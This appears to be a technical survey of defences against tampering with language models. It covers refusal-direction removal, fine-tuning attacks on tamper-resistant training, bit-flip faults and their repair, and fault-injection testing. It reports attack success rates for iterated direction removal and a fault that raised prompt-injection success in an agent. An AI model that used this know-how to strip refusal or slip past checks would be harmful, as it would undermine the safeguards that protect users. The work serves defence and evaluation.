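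Researchers still disagree about whether different refusal directions are separate mechanisms. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, contrast *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, which treats them as distinct, with the later study of eleven kinds of refusal. In that study, steering along any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The directions seemed to affect how the model refused more than whether it refused.

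### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Coalson and Hong tested six jailbreaks, and let three of them adapt by optimising the prompts against each defended model. The average success rate over all six was 1.6% for fail-closed training and between 2.1% and 11.1% for the other defences. The difference between fail-closed training and latent adversarial training, at 2.1%, was not statistically significant. One jailbreak still succeeded against the defended Gemma2-9B in 21.5% of cases.

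Adaptation was more limited in the tests on activations. The researchers did not report on an attacker who removes a direction, measures the model again and repeats the process until refusal fails. Muhamed and colleagues tried this on Llama3-8B with several other defences, for up to eight repetitions:

| Defence | One removal | Worst case with repeated removal |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 75% |
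| ReFAT, which trains refusal with a direction removed | 4.4% | 60% |
| RepBend, which reshapes the activations during training | 4.8% | 58% |

Muhamed and colleagues' own defence, which adds decoy signals to mislead the attacker's measurement, reached 65% in the same test. After eight repetitions, most models could still hold a reasonable conversation, so the attacker had not simply broken them. ReFAT was the exception, with a conversation score of about 4 out of 10.

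Fail-closed training uses a similar series of removals, so a model trained this way might hold up better. But the 17% result shows that the ten rounds of training did not cover every direction. The most informative next test would be to attack the trained model repeatedly.

Brugere and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering seven defences, five attacks and eight models, but it did not include fail-closed training or DeepRefusal. Their own defence, INSEP, is meant to make harmful and harmless prompts look alike along the direction an attacker would measure, without changing the model's answers.

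Each defence's score is the model's resistance to harmful requests multiplied by the quality of its answers and by the share of general knowledge it retained. Every defence except INSEP scored worse than no defence on at least one model, and ReFAT did so on five of the eight. Latent adversarial training almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama-3.2-1B, but the model also refused 86% of the harmless test prompts.

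INSEP's average score was 0.80, compared with 0.47 for undefended models and 0.56 for the next best defence. Brugere and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. The prompts used to compute the attacks largely overlapped with those used to train the defence, which may have inflated INSEP's score.

### Training against changes to the weights

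All the methods so far assume that the attacker removes something from the model as released. An attacker who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, training it further on their own examples. Fail-closed training was not designed for this, and Coalson and Hong did not test it against fine-tuning.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, the best-known attempt to prepare a model for fine-tuning. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the current weights $\theta$. If $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $a$, training lowers

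$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathcal{L}(f_{a(\theta)})\big],$$

the average over many such attacks of a loss that is high when the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals. A second term preserves ordinary answers. The paper reported that TAR was the first method to hold up in its own tests by simulated attackers.

Later evaluations were much less favourable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including versions of Llama-3-8B with TAR, latent adversarial training, circuit breakers and ReFAT. It used nine kinds of tampering, mostly forms of fine-tuning, and searched for the best settings for each attack on each model. The attacked model had to keep at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test.

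All 21 models failed, with worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for how specific and convincing the answers are. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of earlier work, which found that developers often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers had confirmed several hundred at best. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites similar evidence that fine-tuning adapted to the defence defeats tamper-resistant training in general.

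An attacker may not need to fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, removed a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B models protected by TAR or by SEAM, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. On one set of harmful prompts, removing the direction raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. The rate reached 85% in the model with neither defense.

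TAR therefore gave some protection against an attack it was not built for, though the attack still succeeded on more than 60% of another set of prompts. These figures count the attack as successful on a prompt if any of its 96 versions works, so a single attempt would usually succeed less often. Kuo and colleagues also extended both defences to train against the removal of a direction. This lowered the success rates by 10% to 20%, but many harmful requests were still answered.

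Developers of the most capable open models rarely report running such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

The most durable results come from leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, although some attacks on their activations worked surprisingly well in multiple-choice tests. An attacker who disables refusal in such a model still can't extract what it never learned. But filtering protects only the subjects that a developer can do without, and a model still needs to refuse harmful requests that draw on ordinary knowledge.

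## Deciding what happens when a check fails

When a check fails, the operator usually doesn't know why. A transient fault may have already passed, a persistent fault may still be altering every answer, or the alarm may be false. Each case calls for a different response, and the operator often has to choose a response before knowing which case applies.

### The possible responses

| Response | After a transient fault | After a persistent fault | After a false alarm |
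|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | Stops the bad answer, and later requests work normally | Blocks answers until someone removes the fault | The user loses a good answer |
| Rerun the request | Usually gives a correct answer | Usually fails again | Passes if the cause was random, but an unusual prompt may set off the alarm again |
| Reload the weights | Unnecessary if the weights are intact | Removes damage to the loaded weights if the file is clean | Interrupts the service for nothing |
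| Repair the weights | Finds nothing to repair | Fast if only a few weights changed | Finds nothing to repair |
| Reset the machine | Rarely necessary | Clears memory, but not a damaged file or an installed add-on | Interrupts every user |
| Erase secrets | Causes a permanent loss after the fault has gone | Keeps secrets from the attacker, but does not restore service | Causes a permanent loss for nothing |

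A server can withhold an answer only if it runs the check before sending anything, but chat services usually send each word as the model produces it. If the model generates 50 tokens per second and the server holds back a 500-token answer for checking, the user waits ten seconds for the first word.

Rerunning the request is a sensible first step, partly because a second failure suggests that the fault persists. The server also has to recompute the stored attention values, including those of any shared prefix, because a transient fault may have corrupted them.

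Automatic reruns also give an attacker more attempts. Suppose the attacker disturbs every run and the check independently misses 5% of tampered answers. The chance that a tampered answer gets through within $n$ runs is

$$1-0.95^n,$$

which is 5% for one run, 14% for three and 40% for ten. The operator therefore needs a limit on reruns and a stronger response once the server reaches it.

Security chips already escalate in this way. OpenTitan's *Alert Handler Technical Specification* sorts alarms into four classes and suggests grouping them by seriousness and how often they are false. The processor responds first. If it takes too long, or if a class collects too many alarms, separate hardware takes over and can wipe secrets or reset the chip. The chip can therefore respond even when an attacker controls the processor, much as an intruder might control a model's serving software.

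For start-up, OpenTitan suggests shutting down at the first fatal alarm, such as an error in the main memory, and locking that setting so that later software can't weaken it. By default, the chip does nothing about a recoverable encryption error or a fault in a serial port.

### Repairing the weights

Reloading a large model is slow, and a small device may have to fetch the file over an unreliable network. LM-Fix, which detects changed weights by running a fixed test input, can also repair them without reloading the model. When the test fails, the server clears the processor's cache, which removes the fault if it was there, and tests again. If the second test fails, the server compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the damaged layer. Further comparisons identify the affected rows and columns of the weight matrix, and the damaged weights lie where these cross.

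The server then recovers the original values by solving equations. Take a column of three weights, 3, 5 and 2. Before deployment, the operator multiplies it by two test inputs, $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,2,3)$, and stores the results, 10 and 19. If faults later corrupt the first two weights, the server can solve

$$w_1+w_2+2=10,\qquad w_1+2w_2+6=19,$$

which gives $w_1=3$ and $w_2=5$. Each extra test input adds an equation and makes one more weight recoverable. LM-Fix treats the bits of each weight as a whole number, so rounding does not affect the result.

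Tahmasivand and colleagues report that the stored results take up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory and can be used to repair up to 50 weights per layer. That range is plausible, since storing 50 results for a column of 2,048 weights adds 2.4%. Repair was more than 100 times as fast as reloading the whole model, so a model that takes ten seconds to reload would be repaired in less than a tenth of a second. The server then reruns the user's request, and alerts an administrator if faults keep returning.

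LM-Fix repaired every case in the tests against two bit-flip attacks on refusal. It could not repair a model after someone edited the weights to remove the refusal direction, because such an edit changes far more than 50 weights per layer. The stored results also need protection, because an attacker who could alter them might make the repair write wrong weights.

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) focuses on locating the damage. If the operator has a clean copy of the model, the method runs both copies on the same inputs and compares their activations layer by layer. In three example faults in Llama 3.2 3B, the cosine similarity fell to between 0.81 and 0.85 at the damaged layer. The method then compares individual weights only in the part of that layer that differs most, which reduces the comparisons about 100-fold. It located the fault in every reported test on two models,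 and copying back the clean weights fully restored accuracy. However, an operator with a clean copy already running could move users to it immediately and repair the damaged one later.

Without a clean copy, the method adjusts how much each layer contributes. A layer normally adds its result, $F_i(h_i)$, to the activations $h_i$ that it receives. BitFlipScope multiplies that result by a factor $\alpha$:

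$$h_{i+1}=h_i+\alpha F_i(h_i).$$

The method varies $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 1.4 and measures the model's prediction error on 256 test questions. Strengthening a damaged layer greatly increases the error, while weakening it reduces the error. Karamat and colleagues report that this takes 256 passes through a 32-layer model, though their results suggest that 64 would be enough. The method identified the damaged layer in all eight tests where only one layer was damaged.

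The original weights are gone in this case, so the operator switches off the damaged layer by setting $\alpha$ to 0. On a general knowledge test, this raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the fault, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 3.9% to 56%, compared with 69% before the fault.

These are good results for a model that would otherwise be useless, but Karamat and colleagues did not test refusal. The layer they switch off may contribute to refusal, so a model could recover its knowledge and become less safe. BitFlipScope may also miss faults that mainly affect refusal, because it looks for a layer that causes large prediction errors. In the FATCAT experiments, the most damaging persistent faults barely changed general knowledge scores.

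### Erasing secrets, or halting one answer

Some chips respond to tampering by destroying what they protect. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, a summary of the FIPS 140-3 standard for cryptographic hardware, the response to tampering should include immediately erasing all unprotected secrets. A manual for an IBM cryptographic coprocessor, hosted on ManualsOnline, warns that this erasure is irreversible and that removing the batteries also triggers it. The owner then loses the device's factory-certified key, even if the cause was careless maintenance.

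Erasure could make sense for a model with secret weights on a device outside the operator's control. If the device erased the key that decrypts the weights, the operator would lose the use of that device but would still have the model elsewhere. For a model with public weights, erasing them would protect nothing.

Self-Destruct, a defence for language models, sounds similar but erases nothing. In *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor*, Katz, Alon and colleagues (2026) alter the weights so that harmful requests make a calculation overflow. They first compare the activations for 260 harmful and 500 harmless prompts to find directions active only for the harmful ones. They then change one attention head (one of the units that work in parallel within an attention layer) so that activity in those directions produces enormous queries and keys.

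The largest number that bfloat16 can represent is $\Omega\approx3.4\times10^{38}$. The altered weights give the query $q$ and the key $k$ a length of about

$$\sqrt{\Omega}\approx1.8\times10^{19}.$$

Each factor fits within the number format, but the product reaches the format's limit and becomes infinite. Later layers turn the infinity into invalid numbers, and the software can't choose a next token. For most harmless prompts, the added part stays close to zero, so the model works normally. The defence requires no extra computation while the model runs.

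Katz and colleagues tested Self-Destruct on ten models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights, using four sets of attack prompts. It reduced the average attack success rate from 20% to 6%. Among defences that need no second model, it had the lowest average rate on seven of the ten models. But it also raised the average refusal rate on four sets of harmless questions from under 1% to 6%, and the rate reached 21% for Llama 3.2 3B.

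After the overflow, serving software that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities reports an error and stops. Software that always picks the highest-scoring token keeps running and repeats one token, which for Llama 3 was an exclamation mark. The user gets no harmful text in either case, but the operator gets a clear warning only when the software reports an error. The main tests, run in bfloat16, processed one request at a time, so they don't show whether an overflow would disrupt other users' requests on a busy server.

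Attempts to fine-tune the protected models failed at the first step, even on harmless data, because the training calculations produced invalid numbers. The trap protects against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but it also prevents the owner from training the model further. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that an informed person with access to the weights could find and remove it fairly easily.

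Unlike chip erasure, which is permanent and triggered by physical tampering, Self-Destruct responds to the content of a request and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is in effect a second way to refuse. It might still work after a fault had disabled ordinary refusal, which would make it a useful backup, but Katz and colleagues tested it against prompts and fine-tuning, not against flipped bits or steering. An attacker might also keep the trap from triggering by altering the activations before they reach it.

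### Using the alarm to deny service

A response that halts the whole machine can help an attacker who only wants to cause disruption. *SGX-Bomb* (2017) showed this on Intel processors that protect a private area of memory. If the processor detected that this memory had changed, it locked itself until someone rebooted the machine. That was a reasonable response to an attacker with physical access, but *SGX-Bomb* used Rowhammer to trigger the lock from software, so an attacker without physical access could take down the whole computer. Uncorrectable memory errors on a GPU can have a similar effect.

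The harm from an alarm depends on how much the response interrupts service. Suppose a server handles 10,000 requests a day and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of them. If each alarm triggers a one-minute reload, the server is offline for about ten minutes a day, and an attacker who can cause one alarm a minute can keep it offline permanently. If each alarm instead triggers a single ten-second rerun, the same attacker uses up a sixth of the capacity of a server that handles one request at a time.

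Self-Destruct could make such an attack easy. If the serving software crashed whenever a calculation overflowed, anyone could stop the service by typing a harmful request. To prevent this, the operator would need software that confines the error to that one request.

### Learning from whether an alarm occurred

An attacker can also learn from an alarm. Dobraunig, Eichlseder and colleagues showed in *SIFA* (2018) that an attacker can extract a cipher's key even if the chip never releases a faulty result. Some of the programs on the chips encrypted each message twice and released the result only if both runs agreed. The attack can still work because some disturbances leave the result unchanged.

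Suppose a disturbance forces one secret bit to 0. If the bit was 1, the two runs disagree and the chip raises an alarm. If the bit was already 0, nothing changes and the chip releases a correct result. The attacker learns the bit either way. Real faults are less precise, but the method needs only a disturbance that takes effect more often for some secret values than for others. Over many messages, the correct results contain a statistical bias that reveals the key. The researchers did this with low-cost equipment on three implementations of AES. They also defeated designs that scramble a faulty result instead of withholding it.

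Detecting faults was not enough, because whether a fault set off the alarm depended on the secret. *Protecting against Statistical Ineffective Fault Attacks* (Daemen, Dobraunig and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways to remove this dependence. A chip can correct the error, for example by a majority vote among three copies, so that it returns the same answer whether or not a single fault had an effect. Running three copies requires at least three times the computation.

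Daemen and colleagues' main design needs only about twice the computation of a version without fault protection. It splits each secret value into random parts and uses reversible steps, in which any change to the input also changes the output. An ordinary AND operation lacks this property. If one input is 0, a fault in the other input doesn't change the output, so an attacker who causes such a fault and sees no alarm learns that the first input is 0. With random parts and reversible steps, the effect of a single fault no longer depends on the secret value. They also describe checking at more points inside the calculation, which works for any circuit but can need more computation.

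A chip could instead disable itself after a certain number of faults. Dobraunig and colleagues accept that this works if the chip can count faults reliably, but warn that an unstable power supply could cause false alarms and that an attacker may be able to stop the chip from recording a fault.

Alarms could also help an attacker who wants harmful answers from a language model learn which changes a monitor misses, and they might reveal something about the weights if those are secret. The papers on LM-Fix, BitFlipScope and Self-Destruct do not test whether alarms leak information or whether an attacker could use them to deny service, so the evidence for both problems comes from processors and ciphers. Experience with ciphers suggests that returning a correct answer from a clean machine would reveal less than an error message, although the user might still notice the delay.

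### When stopping is not safe

A security chip that stops working rarely injures anyone, so OpenTitan can treat shutdown as the safe state. Stopping a robot arm may be less safe, because the arm may be holding something heavy or moving close to a person. In Horvath and colleagues' robot experiments, the standard software stopped the arm when the model produced invalid numbers.

Halting is a good response when a robot arm moves suddenly and erratically, but how it halts matters. The arm can hold its position while its motors have power. If the software cuts the power and the arm has no brakes, it may fall or drop its load. But if the arm has trapped someone's hand, holding still will keep the hand trapped.

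The arm could instead continue with the last plan that passed the checks. This suits a transient fault, since the arm in those experiments returned to normal within about two seconds. But the plan doesn't reflect anything that has moved since the model made it, and an arm moving at half a metre per second travels a metre in two seconds. If the fault is persistent, the model may never produce a sound plan to replace the old one.

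Moving to a rest position suits a persistent fault better, because the arm can wait somewhere predictable while someone reloads the model. This requires a clear path and a simple controller that works without the model. If a person is leaning over the table, the arm could hit them on its way to the rest position. The operator therefore has to choose the response for each task in advance and give it to a controller that the same fault can't disable.

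## Testing whether the defence holds

A planned response helps only if the check that triggers it catches the fault. Engineers test this by injecting faults and recording what happens. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (1993), Arlat, Costes and colleagues used such tests to estimate how much of the faulty behaviour a system can handle.

### Running a fault-injection campaign

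A fault injection campaign is a long series of runs, usually with one fault in each. The tester first chooses a fault model, which specifies what kind of fault to inject, where and when. A simple fault model is to flip one random bit in one random weight before the language model reads the prompt.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) presents a tool for running fault-injection campaigns on language models. It can imitate a fault in the arithmetic circuits by altering an activation just after the model computes it, or a fault in memory by altering a weight just before the model uses it. The tester also chooses whether the fault occurs while the model processes the prompt, produces the first token or produces a later one. The damage depends on the stage, so a campaign that covers only one stage can be misleading.

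Each faulty run needs a fault-free run to compare it with. To keep random token choices from making the two differ, Huang and colleagues made the model always pick the highest-scoring token. The tester then sorts the faulty runs by outcome:

| Outcome | What the tester sees |
|---|---|
| No effect | The same output as in the fault-free run |
| Detected | An alarm from the defence |
| Crash | A program that stops or hangs |
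| Silent corruption | A different output and no alarm |

For language models, the last category is very broad. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as silently corrupted if even one token differs from the fault-free answer. Under this definition, a harmless synonym counts the same as instructions for a weapon, so a test of safeguards also has to record whether the model still refuses.

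Campaigns also differ in how closely they imitate the hardware. Changing weights and activations in software is fast but misses many effects of real faults. Chai and colleagues instead altered individual GPU instructions, which is slower. Most of the crashes they could explain came from illegal memory accesses, which a test that only edits weights would not produce. Simulating the chip's circuits is even more realistic, but far too slow for most work on language models.

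For a short program, a tester can try every fault that the fault model allows. Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, describes a tool that disturbs each instruction of a function in turn in *Integrating fault injection in development workflows*. The tool found nine weak points in one version of a PIN check. Storing the yes-or-no result in a more robust form reduced these to two, and handling empty inputs separately removed the rest. But the tool tests only single faults, because the number of combinations grows too quickly, and Ledger warns that it can't find weaknesses caused by effects outside the fault model.

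### Detection coverage

Detection coverage is the share of faults that a defence detects. It depends heavily on which faults the tester counts. Suppose that a campaign injects 10,000 faults, of which 9,000 have no effect, the defence detects 800, 150 cause a crash and 50 cause silent corruption. Coverage of the faults that had an effect is

$$\frac{800}{800+150+50}=80\%.$$

If the tester counts a crash as a detection, since someone will notice it, coverage rises to 95%. A paper could also report that 99.5% of faults caused no silent corruption, but most of those faults would have had no effect anyway.

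Published results for models also use different denominators, which readers need to know before comparing them. The detection rates for LM-Fix count every flipped bit, including flips that barely changed the model. The rates for the robot arm's invalid-number check count only faults that noticeably changed the planned movement.

### How many faults to inject

Large models have too many possible faults to try them all, so testers take a random sample. To estimate the share of faults with a particular outcome to within a margin $e$, they need about

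$$n=\frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

injections, where $p$ is the expected share and $z$ depends on the confidence level. With 99% confidence ($z=2.58$), a margin of one percentage point and the most cautious value of $p$, which is 0.5, this comes to about 16,600.

*Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) tested fault sampling on a small network whose configuration memory had 1.9 million possible faults. Results from a sample of about 16,000 faults agreed with those from a sample of 194,000, but a sample sized for a five-point margin of error was unreliable. The formula for sample size does not include the size of the model, so testing a model with billions of weights requires about the same number of runs, although each run takes longer.

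Testers can often use fewer runs if they choose the sample carefully. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the effect of a flipped bit depends on the number it belongs to. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number makes 0.5 enormous, as in the Ranger example, but turns 3 into almost zero. TreeFI divides the values in each layer into ranges that respond similarly to a flip, then injects more faults into ranges where values are common or the effect is hard to predict. On image classifiers, it needed on average 45 times fewer injections into activations than an earlier method, and 11 times fewer into weights.

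A more efficient sample still tests only the kinds of fault its fault model includes. Bires and colleagues flip single bits and acknowledge that real faults may change several at once. In the FATCAT experiments, for example, memory encryption turned one disturbance into eight random numbers.

### Why 3,000 clean trials are not enough

A margin of one percentage point is too wide for a failure that should almost never happen. Suppose instead that a tester injects 3,000 random faults and sees no silent failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

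$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%.$$

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one random fault in 1,000 causes a silent failure.

This result is weaker evidence for the detector than it appears, because many of the faults may have been harmless. In the study of the small network, about 94% of faults never affected the output. If the same were true here, only about 190 of the 3,000 faults would have mattered, and the same calculation would show only that the detector misses fewer than about 1.6% of those.

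The bound also doesn't cover faults that an attacker chooses, because random testing estimates the average effect of a fault, while security against a skilled attacker depends on the worst fault the attacker can cause. Suppose a model has 8 billion 16-bit weights, or 128 billion bits, and flipping any one of 100 particular bits would remove refusal without raising an alarm. The chance that 3,000 random flips include at least one of those bits is about one in 400,000, so the defence would almost certainly pass the test. An attacker who knew those bits and could flip one of them would succeed every time.

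### A harmless average and a harmful fault

*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, October 2026) reports a fault of this kind in agents, which are programs in which a language model uses tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. The researchers ran agents 6,814 times on 218 tasks, with a fault in more than 4,300 of those runs. For each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, which is more than common GPU error correction can repair, and left the fault in place for the whole run.

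One set of tasks tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. Rubey and colleagues compared only pairs of runs in which the agent completed its proper task both with and without the fault, so that they wouldn't count a broken agent as a safe one. Another set of tasks gave agents the chance to choose a harmful action.

| Model | Successful prompt injections, without and with faults | Harmful actions, without and with faults |
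|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7%, 32.5% | 33.3%, 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6%, 3.0% | 5.6%, 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3%, 49.7% | 5.6%, 4.5% |

On average, random faults had almost no effect on prompt injection. The researchers then took one fault that had caused an injection to succeed and repeated it in Qwen3.6-27B across all the prompt-injection tasks. The injection success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The agent completed 58% of its proper tasks, compared with 56% before, so a test of ordinary performance would have missed the fault. A digest of the weights would have revealed it.

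Both results can be true because such faults may be rare. If one fault in 200 raised the success rate by 12 percentage points and the others did nothing, the average would rise by only 0.06 points. The researchers chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, so the experiment shows that dangerous faults exist but not how common they are.

The results on harmful actions are harder to interpret. The rate rose by nine points for Qwen3.6-27B and fell slightly for the other two models. Agents' behaviour varies between runs even without faults, and Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from this variation. The increase in one model justifies further testing, but it isn't yet good evidence that random faults make agents more harmful.

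Agents also recovered from some errors. When a fault made an agent call a tool incorrectly, the agent sometimes detected that the call had done nothing and tried again. Between 3% and 26% of runs with this error still completed the task correctly, depending on the model. Agents never recovered when the model repeated a single token until it reached its output limit. These runs accounted for 96% of the extra text that faults produced, so unusually long output is an easy sign to monitor. Monitoring length would miss the subtler cases, in which the agent made a valid call with a wrong number in it.

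### Soft errors in language models

Soft errors are accidental transient faults, typically caused by radiation or electrical noise. Chai and colleagues injected them into six small models, with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights, running on an Nvidia A100. 21.7% of runs crashed or gave a different output with one fault per run, and 85.6% did with eight.

This is almost exactly what we would expect if each fault acted independently:

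$$1-(1-0.217)^8\approx 86\%.$$

The type of failure also changed. Crashes increased rapidly with the number of faults, while silent corruption grew much more slowly, probably because many runs crashed before they could finish with a wrong answer. A single fault is less likely to cause a failure, but any failure it does cause is more likely to be silent. A campaign that injects many faults at once to save time could therefore overstate how well a system reveals its errors.

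Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the weights of models with about 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, then examined the wrong answers the models gave to mathematics and programming problems. At low bit-flip rates, these answers were mostly fluent text with faulty reasoning. On the mathematics problems, higher rates led to answers that switched between languages or stopped early, and eventually to meaningless tokens. On the programming problems, the answers changed abruptly from faulty reasoning to meaningless tokens.

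Results at the lowest error rates need some caution. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has about 112 billion bits, so an error rate of one in a trillion flips a bit in only about one trial in nine. Wen and colleagues ran ten trials at each setting, and most of those at the lowest rates would have contained no fault, so some of the faulty reasoning is probably the model's ordinary mistakes. One error per billion bits is a much better test, because the same model would have about 112 flips per trial.

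Neither study measured refusal, so their results don't show how often an accident would remove a safeguard. They do help an operator estimate how often accidents will disrupt a service, and they suggest that the failures hardest to notice come from small amounts of damage.

### Rating an attack by what it requires

Smart-card evaluators check whether any attack succeeds and estimate how difficult the easiest successful one is. The European Union's certification scheme uses a points system, set out in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Evaluators give points for the time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment that an attack needs, and for the number of cards it uses up. They score developing the attack and repeating it on another card separately, assuming that whoever repeats it has full instructions from the original attacker.

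The following example uses ENISA's point values for an invented attack:

| Factor | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than a month: 3 | Less than a day: 3 |
| Skill | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 |
| Number of cards | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 13 | 9 |

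The total is 22, so this card would be rated enhanced-basic. A product whose easiest attack scores below 16 gets no rating. Scores of 16 to 20 count as resistance to attackers with basic potential, 21 to 24 as enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 as moderate, and 31 or more as high.

Ratings can fall as tools become cheaper. ENISA generally treats equipment costing up to €10,000 as standard and up to €200,000 as specialised. If standard equipment became good enough for the attack in the example, the total would fall to 18 and the same card would be rated basic.

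The scheme also accounts for help that an evaluator has but a real attacker might not, such as a sample card with its protections switched off. It adds as many as nine points if the manufacturer guards such samples closely and none if anyone can get one. Public copies of a language model give an attacker a similar advantage, as they did in the FATCAT experiments. Evaluators must also consider attacks on the card's own sensors, such as disconnecting them or exploiting gaps in what they measure.

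Papers on model defences more often report an attack success rate, which doesn't measure how much work the attack took. The difference between developing an attack and repeating it matters especially for open weights. Removing refusal from a model may take some skill the first time, but once someone publishes the edited file, others only have to download it.

### The RP2350 challenge

A manufacturer can also invite the public to attack its product. In August 2024 Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, launched the RP2350 microcontroller and offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from it. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), the secret was a 128-bit value protected by secure boot, which allows only signed software to run, and by a lock on the memory that held it.

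Nobody won in the first month. Raspberry Pi extended the deadline to the end of the year, doubled the prize, and then received four valid entries. It announced the results in *Security through transparency* in January 2025 and paid all four entrants in full. Hextree, a security company Raspberry Pi had hired to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack.

| Protection | Result |
|---|---|
| Secure boot | Two entrants got unsigned software to run |
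| Detectors for disturbances in the supply voltage | Caught many disturbances, but missed enough to make attacks feasible, and did not react to some other methods |
| Test readings of known data, to reveal faults while the chip reads its security settings | One entrant altered the settings without the readings revealing it |
| Random delays | Hextree found that an attacker could measure them |
| Lock on the secret memory | Hextree got past it with two faults |
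| Memory cells that are hard to read directly | One team read them in pairs, but could not yet fully separate the two bits in each pair |

None of these protections fully withstood an attacker with physical access to the chip. But every winning entry needed that access, so the contest produced no remote attacks. That is a meaningful success for a device on a network, though less so for one that an attacker can buy or steal.

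One of the attacks succeeded even though the program that accepted commands had been written to resist faults. A function behind it lacked that protection and treated its inputs as already safe. A model's defences could have a similar gap if a well-protected check passes its result to unprotected code that decides whether to release the answer.

Raspberry Pi said afterwards that it had overestimated how effective its voltage detectors were, how difficult it was to cause several faults reliably, and how much laser attacks cost. Owners of existing chips had no remedy for two of the five attacks, and one of the remedies for the other three prevented them from updating the chip's software over USB. CCC's *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*, which announces a talk by two people who each found one of the attacks, describes mitigations in a later revision of the chip.

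Nobody won in the first month, and one winner described months of work with many dead ends, so a short contest may end before good attackers have finished. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* describes a second contest, on reading secret keys from the chip's power use. Nobody had won it after almost six months, so the company removed one of the protections to make the problem easier. Six months without a winner is better evidence that a defence holds than one month, but how much better depends on how many capable people tried.

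### Questions to ask about a model defence

A reader can judge most claims about a model defence by asking six questions.

1. What could the attacker reach? A check of the weights may work perfectly and still miss steering. The answer should cover the stored weights, loaded weights, activations and checking code separately, and say how long the change lasted.

2. Did the attacker know about the defence? Tests with random faults or older attacks can't answer this. Circuit breakers, for example, did well on Llama3-8B when researchers removed a refusal direction once, but not when they repeated the removal. A good test also states which secrets, such as a key, the attacker did not have.

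3. How large was the model, and was it a language model? The developers of RADAR and NeuroPots tested them on image classifiers, and the FATCAT attacks used small language models. A result may not carry over to a model hundreds of times larger, in either direction.

4. How often did the defence raise false alarms? The answer should give the number of normal requests tested, because zero false alarms in 100 requests is compatible with a rate of almost 3%. For a defence that works through training, the equivalent is how often the model refuses harmless requests. The severity of the missed cases also matters. *Artificial neural networks for online error detection* (2021), which concerns faults in processors, reports the average size of the errors that a detector misses as well as their number. For a language model, a missed change of wording matters far less than a missed harmful answer.

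5. What was the overhead, and on what workload? An average slowdown of 2% can hide a long wait before the first word of an answer. Memory, extra hardware and lost accuracy count too. An overhead measured during training, as for SpareTrain, may not apply to a server that only answers requests.

6. Did anyone attack the checker? The test should include attempts to alter the reference, skip the comparison, silence the alarm and interfere with the response. If the researchers assumed that these were out of reach, the operator has to make sure that the same is true of the real system.
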